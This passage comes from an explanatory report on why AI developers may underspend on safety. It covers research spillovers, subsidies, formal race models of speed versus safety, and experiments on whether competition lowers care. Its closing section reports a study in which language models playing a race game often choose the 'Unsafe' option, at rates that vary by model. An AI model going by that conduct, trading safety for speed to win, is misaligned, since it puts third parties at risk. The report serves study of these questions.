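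A developer may still prefer to keep its own research secret. If one of the three did so while the other two kept sharing, the other two would have to raise their spending to $7.1 billion each. The secretive developer could then use half of their research and cut its own spending to $3.5 billion. This assumes that a catastrophe at a rival would not harm it. If one company's accident would turn the public against the whole industry, each developer has more reason to help the others avoid one.

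Better safety knowledge can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's reference case, three racing companies have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they learned 25 percent more from safety research each month and kept the same speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. But they would race faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan considers, the extra speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Shared safety research still helps in this model, but it speeds up the race, whereas shared findings about capabilities would slow it.

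### What research in other industries returns

Spillovers are hard to measure because a company's research affects other companies in two ways. It can help those that use similar technology and take sales from those that sell similar products. If the second effect were larger, companies might do too much research. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects with data on American firms, using changes in federal and state tax incentives to identify cause and effect. They found that the spillovers were much larger than the effect of lost sales, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it.

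Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the analysis to 1,985 firms and to data through 2015. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales across industries to measure how directly the firms competed. An extra dollar of research returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company, a ratio of about 4, up from 3 in the earlier study. The size of the spillover is uncertain, however, because the estimated benefit of other firms' research to a company's market value shrank by two thirds when Lucking and colleagues used tax changes to isolate cause and effect.

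Publicly funded research may return even more. Fieldhouse and Mertens report social returns of 140 to 210 percent for American government research outside defense, but no measurable productivity gains from defense research within 15 years. They also describe a study in which small companies with Department of Energy research grants captured only 25 to 50 percent of the value of their work, as measured by patents. Innovation Growth Lab's *Evidence Review Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) also concludes that social returns are well above private ones.

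In the three-developer example, the last dollar of safety spending saves the group $2 for every dollar it saves the developer. That ratio is at the low end of estimates for research in general, so the example's spillover is probably not too high for published methods, but it may be too high for safety budgets as a whole, which also pay for security and for testing particular models.

Lucking and colleagues found that companies did more research when others with similar technology did more, whereas the developer in the example cuts its own spending by 50 cents for every extra dollar a rival spends. A 10 percent rise in that outside research was associated with a 12.5 percent rise in a company's own research relative to its sales. New findings elsewhere may make a company's own research more productive. The same could happen in AI safety, where a good public interpretability tool gives a developer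 a reason to hire people who can use it. Spillovers would then raise safety spending, but each developer would still spend too little because it would ignore the value of its work to others.

### How much safety research developers publish

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives the newest count, using a language model to classify 55,794 papers from the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. The number about AI safety rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025, and 999 in 2026 even before that year's NeurIPS. Safety's share of all accepted papers grew from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

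Most of these papers came from outside the leading developers. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together that is about a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers, with any paper shared between these companies counted more than once. The count missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, so the true share is somewhat higher.

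Conference papers are also a poor measure of what developers publish, because much safety work appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* found 86 research posts of all kinds on Anthropic's blog from 2021 to 2025, compared with its 51 safety papers at conferences.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The topics were mostly ones where rivals could use the findings. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, with 457. The study also found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which are done before release.

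These counts show that a lot of safety knowledge reaches rivals, but they can't show whether developers produce enough of it. A company could publish more papers because it did more research or because it published a larger share of the research it did.

### Private rewards and outside funding

Developers get something from publishing, or they wouldn't do it. Publication helps them recruit, because researchers often want others to see their work, and it may also build trust with customers and governments. In the example, these private returns to safety research would close the whole gap if each dollar of research brought the developer 50 cents' worth of recruitment and goodwill. That is conceivable, since companies compete for leading researchers with what *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes as "ever-growing pay packages".

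But recruits and the public reward impressive results. They probably give little credit for a failed experiment, even if reading about it would save three rivals from repeating it. And a developer that gains more from publishing a result than it loses by helping its competitors may still have done too little research.

A stronger objection is that some safety research improves the product. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as facts. They discourage customers from using AI for important work, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Developers therefore have good reason to fix such faults and need no subsidy to do so.

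Even then, a developer may not get all the benefit. In Tsoy's model, the firms that build products on a language model don't fully pay its provider for the value that greater safety creates. The commercial argument is weakest for rare catastrophes, because few customers will notice that a developer has prevented one. Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70 percent wanted a higher priority for safety research. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples in the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is a reasonable reading, but the survey measures opinions about priorities, not the size of the shortfall.

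Developers are also less willing to share safety research that has commercial value. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also advances capabilities, and that governments may want to keep such work from other countries. Companies have a similar reason to keep it from rivals. Developers may therefore do plenty of commercially useful safety research without sharing it. They may share less profitable safety research freely but do too little of it.

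Outside money already pays for some of the research that developers don't fund. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund, financed jointly with several philanthropic donors, that started with just over $10 million. Of the conference papers on safety, 120 credited the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, more than ten times as many as credited any other philanthropic funder. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from elsewhere, though. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers available in full had a link to one of the safety organizations or funders listed in the study.

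Such funding adds less than it seems to if it replaces work that developers would have done themselves. Suppose a government in the example paid for $3 billion of research that all three developers could use in full. Each would cut its own spending by $1.5 billion, leaving its protection and the overall risk unchanged. The grant would still save money, because it would replace $4.5 billion of partly duplicated work.

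That result is extreme because it depends on the assumption that all safety research is interchangeable. Grants for exploratory work, which no developer would have funded, would replace much less private spending. Lucking and colleagues found that research by others can even encourage companies to do more of their own, and Fieldhouse and Mertens report such an effect for American defense research.

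### Subsidies, matched funding and pooled research

Matched funding avoids this problem because it lowers what each additional dollar of research costs the developer. If a government paid half of each developer's safety spending in the example, each would choose the joint optimum of $6.0 billion. The subsidy would cost taxpayers $9 billion but produce only $2.1 billion of additional research, since most of it would replace money developers would have spent anyway. The net benefit to society would be about $0.9 billion, so the policy would be worthwhile only if raising the $9 billion in taxes did less damage than that. With the flattest curve in the table, a $40 billion subsidy would produce a benefit of about $12 billion, roughly three times as much per dollar of subsidy.

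The government would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Companies would have a strong incentive to label product development as safety research, and because the two overlap, mislabeling would often be hard to prove.

Subsidizing a developer's chips would be easier to administer, but it could backfire. In Jensen and colleagues' model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning a prize but can make safety harder to achieve. A disaster harms every company and cancels the prize.

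When the companies are identical, cheaper compute reduces the chance of disaster only if θ < α/β. Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. If safety and performance respond equally to compute, α/β is 1, and cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely whenever a 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent, because the companies put too much of the extra compute into performance.

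Giving one company a small discount on compute often increases the risk. A large enough discount can make the risk as low as one likes, because rivals fall so far behind that the favored company can devote itself to safety. Jensen and colleagues find that even favoring the company that cares most about safety often makes things worse when that company is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

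These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of assumptions, not from a proof. The result about large discounts also depends on a prize of fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, the favored company would have a reason to keep improving it even after its rivals had dropped out. A government would also have to be willing to create something close to a monopoly. It seems safer to pay for specific safety research than to hand out chips and hope companies use them well.

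Pooling research could do more than extra spending. If the three developers in the example ran a joint safety lab and could each use all of its findings, the best total budget would be $12.8 billion, compared with the $15.9 billion they now spend separately. Each would have more protection than if it spent the optimal $6.0 billion without better sharing. Spending and expected losses together would fall from $21.9 billion to $14.8 billion, whereas raising each developer's spending to $6.0 billion without better sharing would reduce the total only to $21.0 billion. In practice, a joint lab would gain less because developers have to adapt any method to their own models.

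*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* recommends that developers cooperate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. But each participant would be tempted to contribute less. If all three promised to spend $6.0 billion each and two kept their word, the third could spend only $4.6 billion and be about $0.4 billion better off, after counting its greater risk.

Trout suggests that compulsory insurance could solve this. If developers had to insure one another through a mutual company they jointly owned, the company would save money whenever research made any of them safer, so it would have a reason to fund that research. No developer could avoid contributing. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on existing products, and considers this exploratory work the most neglected.

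Governments could also make it easier for outsiders to do the research. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* proposes requiring each developer to release a small model distilled from (trained to imitate) its large one. Independent researchers could study the small model, and the developer could apply their findings to the large one. According to the paper, the developer would need to do one extra distillation run. The benefit depends on whether findings about the small model also hold for the large one, which is least likely for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

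## The race account: models of competition to be first

According to the race account, private safety spending is too low mainly because a careful developer may lose to a faster one. A developer with no competitors would still spend too little on safety if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Supporters of this view can cite the heads of AI companies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this to mean that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same. If so, both are going faster than they would without rivals. But executives lose nothing by saying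 this, and the condition will probably never be met, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

A better argument is that the delay caused by safety work can cost a developer far more than the work itself. The developer can budget for the staff and chips the work requires, but if the delay makes it come second, it might lose a large part of its value.

### How delay raises the price of safety

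Suppose three equally strong developers compete for a prize of $600 billion, perhaps the extra profit from having the first model of a new kind. Each has a one in three chance of winning, worth $200 billion. If one developer skips a month of testing, its chance might rise to 40 percent, worth $240 billion, while each rival's chance falls to 30 percent, worth $180 billion. The developer gains $40 billion, and its two rivals together lose the same amount. A contest is the part of competition in which arriving earlier wins a prize from rivals without making the prize larger. If all three skip the month, each again has a one in three chance, but all three models are less well tested. Gan separates the contest from discounting and from the risk that each company imposes on the others.

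In the running example, suppose each dollar of safety spending also causes a delay that reduces the developer's expected prize by a dollar. Each dollar spent on safety then costs the developer $2 in total, so c = 2 in the formula. With the developer's losses still capped at $1 trillion, its privately optimal spending falls from $4.6 billion to 2 ln(0.02 × 1,000 / 4), or $3.2 billion. The chance of catastrophe doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, and society's expected loss rises from $40 billion to $80 billion.

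If one developer alone went back to spending $4.6 billion, it would pay $1.4 billion more for safety and give up $1.4 billion of expected prize, but reduce its own expected loss by only $2 billion. It would be about $0.8 billion worse off. If all three went back together, nobody's chance of winning would change and each would be $0.6 billion better off.

Whether competition is the main source of the gap depends on how expensive delay is. In the example, the cap on losses reduces safety spending by $6 billion, and the race reduces it by only another $1.4 billion. For the race alone to reduce spending as much as the cap does, each dollar of safety spending would have to lower the expected prize by $19, which is not an absurd figure. If the month of testing in the $600 billion contest costs $5 billion, each dollar spent on it also lowers the expected prize by $8. At $9, a developer worth $1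 trillion would spend nothing on safety.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, in which n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

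A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But there was already a 1/n chance that the team would win, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

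s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own lack of caution, so it cuts safety further. A higher μ means that skill matters more than taking risks, which makes cutting safety less useful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

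| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These figures aren't forecasts. They are high partly because, in this model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The comparisons between them are more interesting, especially the finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

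When capabilities are public, the second-strongest team could overtake the strongest by cutting safety, so the strongest has to keep its own safety level low enough to prevent this. If its lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, the highest level it can choose is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), its safety level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when a race is close, so they don't react to it.

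These results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both the importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

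The model's main weakness is that teams choose their safety level once and can't react to what the others do. A team that slows down therefore can't persuade its rivals to follow.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

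If the same total resources are split among more companies, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' usual result, although in this model the companies also affect when AGI arrives.

More surprisingly, when the market exceeds a critical size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, whereas in a smaller market a company can expect to gain from it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as saying that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

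To see how this can be rational, suppose a company that built AGI would have a 40 percent chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that cost every company $1 trillion. Its expected loss would be $200 billion ($400 billion minus $600 billion). If a rival built AGI instead, the company would have no chance of the gain, and its expected loss would be $600 billion. It would therefore rather win the race than lose it, even though it would be better off if nobody finished.

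This could explain why the head of a company would sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible. It doesn't show that any company is in this position, which depends on how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

### When two companies can keep to a safe pace

Unlike the earlier models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for companies' ability to watch each other and change speed. In its model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of full speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it hasn't happened yet. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever.

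Developing at full speed makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and reduces its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. Two firms that race develop at full speed forever. Two firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Which of these can last depends on whether the hazard λ is above or below two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

These apply directly when the hazard is the same at every distance beyond the safe level. If the hazard rises with distance, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable to the firms.

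Suppose full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent, while safety knowledge improves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5 percent and 20 percent a year.

If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, the firms can't keep to a safe pace. When both race, each firm's profit grows 5 percentage points a year faster than when both pace themselves, which more than offsets the risk to that profit. Both firms do better by racing, so they aren't trapped in the race. But a hazard of 4 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years. The firms would accept that risk because they count only their own profits, so an agreement between them wouldn't help the public.

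Between 5 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both possible outcomes. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better by racing too. Hassabis and Amodei seem to have described this situation.

If the hazard is above 20 percent, pacing is still possible but unconditional racing no longer is. A firm that is slightly ahead can wait at the safe level until its rival catches up, and until then neither firm is beyond that level. The firm gives up 20 percentage points of growth a year but avoids a larger hazard. So a leader gains by slowing down briefly, even if it knows its rival won't.

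Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because less growth has to be given up. If safety knowledge improved at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety knowledge leads companies to race faster, although the overall risk still falls.

The case for voluntary restraint is weaker if capabilities are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle. A pause then leaves the firms exposed for a long time while safety knowledge catches up, and in the model the leader never stops racing. The model takes the rate of safety progress as given, so it is about how long firms wait rather than how much research they pay for.

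Pacing is harder to sustain when each firm can see its rival's models only after a lag, when the rival releases them. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With the same growth rates, a hazard of 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 20 percent, the paper's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about five months. With a hazard of 10 percent, they can sustain it with a lag of up to 2.4 years, because a race would be more dangerous to the firm that started it.

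Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an organization that tests AI models, could work inside each company and track its research. This would help only in the middle range of risk, because transparency can't give firms an interest in slowing down where they don't already have one.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

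Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan's players are two countries, although the argument could apply to companies. AGI is worth V if it works, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it fails, both players lose D. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The two expected payoffs are

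Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player deploys as soon as V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

The earlier example has a 40 percent chance of success and a $1 trillion loss for each player if AGI causes a catastrophe. If deployment also costs $100 billion and the winner takes everything, a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth $250 billion. But leading has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than $1.75 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a player deploys there despite expecting a loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If it cost each player $2 trillion, the region would extend to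 $3.25 trillion.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following, which assumes that someone will deploy regardless. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $300 billion and the follower $600 billion, but neither loses anything if neither deploys. A player that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too.

If the catastrophe cost each player less than $500 billion, deploying would pay even if the rival was certain to wait. Above $500 billion, both players could choose to wait if each expected the other to wait.

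Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get a similar result. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and accelerating means doing less to reduce risk. Once the perceived harms of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the opponent is already racing. The distinction is fair, but it means that the catastrophe fails to deter in Tan's model because each player is sure the other will deploy, not simply because both would suffer from it.

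The cancellation also depends on a developer influencing the risk only through its timing. In the running example, a developer's safety spending lowers the chance that its own model causes a catastrophe, so a larger loss makes it spend more. The same is true in *Racing to the Precipice*, where enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity and more safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain.

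A narrower version of Tan's point is correct, which is that a developer can't reduce the risk from its rivals' models by spending on the safety of its own. If each of two rivals had a 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that also destroyed the developer in the running example, the developer's expected loss would rise by about $8 billion, but the best amount for it to spend on its own model would still be $3.2 billion. Dziuda's explanation for why companies race at a loss relies on the same idea.

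Tan adds that a player may believe it is more careful than its rival, in which case fear of catastrophe makes it hurry to deploy first. In the example, if a player put its own chance of success at 45 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, it would deploy once AGI was worth about $111 billion instead of $250 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, it would deploy even if AGI was worth nothing. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, at most one of whom can be right about being the safest.

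These models differ on what would follow a serious accident that falls short of a global catastrophe. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was higher could move them from the region where they must race to one where they can slow down. Such a shift seems more plausible for companies that can see what their rivals are doing.

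### Resources, restraint and information

The models also differ on whether giving developers more resources makes them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on the risk once it arrives depends on the number of companies. Extra resources can reduce the risk below the critical market size, since developers can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they increase it above that size. A likely reason is that a company with something to gain from AGI wants to protect that gain, while one racing only to avoid losing uses the extra resources to move faster.

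This result, like Jensen and colleagues' finding that cheaper compute can either lower or raise the risk, is a reason not to assume that limiting chips would make a race safer. But neither model is precise enough for a government to determine whether a limit would raise or lower the risk in the present market.

Whether one company's restraint slows its rivals depends on what the rivals expect it to do next. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can slow its competitors by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, and that this can leave all the companies better off.

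A temporary slowdown may achieve nothing. In one case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had responded by keeping to a safe pace, the same slowdown would have ended the race permanently.

*Racing to Ruin* examines what it takes for rivals to respond to each other. Two firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but in several versions of the model that limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point. Under these conditions, competition may add fairly little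 to the danger, though even a monopolist ignores the harm to everyone else.

The outcome changes if a firm suspects that its rival might never stop. When trust is low enough, the firms always race until there is a disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can worsen the outcome at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

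These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but they differ mostly because of what the companies learn and when. In *Racing to the Precipice*, companies learn how close the race is and can respond only by cutting safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models they see what a rival is doing and can respond to it. Tan expects monitoring to reassure players while AGI is still far off, but warns that a laggard that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

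Verifying whether rival AI companies are keeping to an agreed pace would therefore be better than publishing a ranking of who is ahead. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an evaluator who can tell whether a company is going too fast will also know how far it has got.

### Why racing companies may ask for common rules

A company in a race has a selfish reason to want a rule that slows everyone down. Suppose that a catastrophe at any of the three developers in the running example would destroy all three. In the race, each developer spends $3.2 billion on safety and faces a 0.4 percent risk from each of the three models, so its safety spending plus its expected loss comes to $15.2 billion. If a law required each developer to spend $6.8 billion, the amount that maximizes their joint profit, that total would fall to $8.8 billion per developer. None would fall behind the others,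 because the law would delay them all equally.

A law requiring the social optimum of $10.6 billion would cost each developer $10.9 billion in total. Developers would prefer this law to the race, but they would like the weaker law better. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation and still lobby against the strictest proposals.

Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes from his model that companies may support common rules partly out of self-interest, because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The rules must also cover all serious rivals. If a strong foreign developer were exempt, the others would still lose part of the prize to it with every month they waited.

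*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two companies whose products become better and safer the longer they work on them. The company that releases first gets more than half of the market. Qi separates the harm that even a monopolist would do by ignoring safety from the extra harm of releasing early to beat a rival.

The second effect can be large even when the advantage of being first is modest. In Qi's worked example, the gap between a product's quality and its maximum shrinks at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, and companies discount the future at 10 percent. A monopolist would release after 2.4 years, at 91 percent of maximum quality. If there were two competitors and the first to release got 60 percent of the market, the first release would come after about nine months, at 51 percent.

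A minimum safety standard works well in this model, because a company can't get ahead by releasing a product that fails it. A compulsory waiting period doesn't work well, because Qi assumes that a company must stop improving its product after submitting it for review. With a three-month wait, companies would submit three months earlier and release at the same time as before, but at 37 percent of maximum quality instead of 51 percent. The result would be different if companies could fix the problems that reviewers found, which is usually the purpose of a safety review.

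Tan favors sharing the prize. In the suicide region example, guaranteeing the follower 46 percent of AGI's value would raise the threshold for deployment from $250 billion to $3.25 trillion, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. Tan calls this the social optimum, but it leaves out everyone else's losses. A company that expected to win would have little reason to agree to give up such a large share.

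All these remedies are based on the assumption that companies move too fast. But competition can also slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Critics of regulation, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, suspect another motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead the market. A rule with high fixed costs would do that, and its supporters would describe it in the same terms as a rule meant to end a race. A company's willingness to accept limits that hurt it as much as they hurt its smaller competitors would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements. But a rule that drove out smaller competitors might still make the race safer, because companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues'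 model put less of their resources into speed when they have fewer competitors.

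## Experiments and other industries on whether competition lowers care

The race models predict that people who gain by finishing first will take less care when they have rivals. Researchers can't assign some AI companies to race and others to work alone, so the evidence comes from experiments with paid volunteers and from studies of scientists and nuclear power plants.

### A race for two pounds

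Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each person played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 4.8 pence per round instead of 2 if the rival chose Safe, and 4 pence instead of 1.2 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players got £1 each.

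The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race (the average length under these rules) and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

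| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56% |

Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe move against a careful rival turned a tie into a win and added only 10 percentage points of risk. With a maximum of 10 percent, players hardly faced a dilemma, because two who always chose Unsafe scored slightly better than two who never chose it.

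Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions held. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part, since South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups isn't statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

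The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were 2.4 times as high. This fits the idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies may hold back as long as their rivals do. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for such patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the link may not be causal, since each player's moves depend on everything both have done so far.

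The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is even weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only if they had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose it again. The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, unlike in AI development, where a developer in second place can still cause a disaster. A player who expected to lose could therefore collect the higher payment each round at no risk.

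The biggest limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because we don't know how often participants would have chosen Unsafe without one. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment leaves out harm to other people, which accounts for most of the gap in the running example.

### Experiments that compare competition with no competition

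*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared people who competed with people who didn't. Participants gathered data and then guessed the answer to a question. More data made a guess more accurate but took longer to gather. People who competed gathered less data before guessing. A developer deciding how long to test a model faces a similar choice, although a wrong guess in a laboratory game harms nobody else.

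In a much larger study, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, and within each one to a competitive or noncompetitive version. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants.

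On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations, but the effect varied a lot between designs. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, competition would have improved behavior in roughly 30 percent of designs. There was some evidence of harm, but only in the half of the designs that other teams rated lower in quality. This is a reason for caution about relying on any single experiment, including the AI race game, because a different design might well have given the opposite answer.

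This does little to weaken the race account, however. On that account, careful companies lose time and therefore customers, which would happen even if competition didn't change their morals. Tiokhin and Derex's game tests this, which makes it more relevant than an experiment in which honest participants lose a few pence but no time, even though the game is far smaller.

One of the 45 teams wrote in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of its contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. If that held for AI, regulators should worry most about the companies that are behind. But this was another pattern found after the fact, and nobody had replicated it when the team wrote.

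### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race game. People had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model's play also varied less than the human group's. When the researchers sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, the human games covered all of them, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

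People didn't follow the theory closely either. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. According to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the model with its main settings predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. It matched the human results only after its creators added a lot of random behavior.

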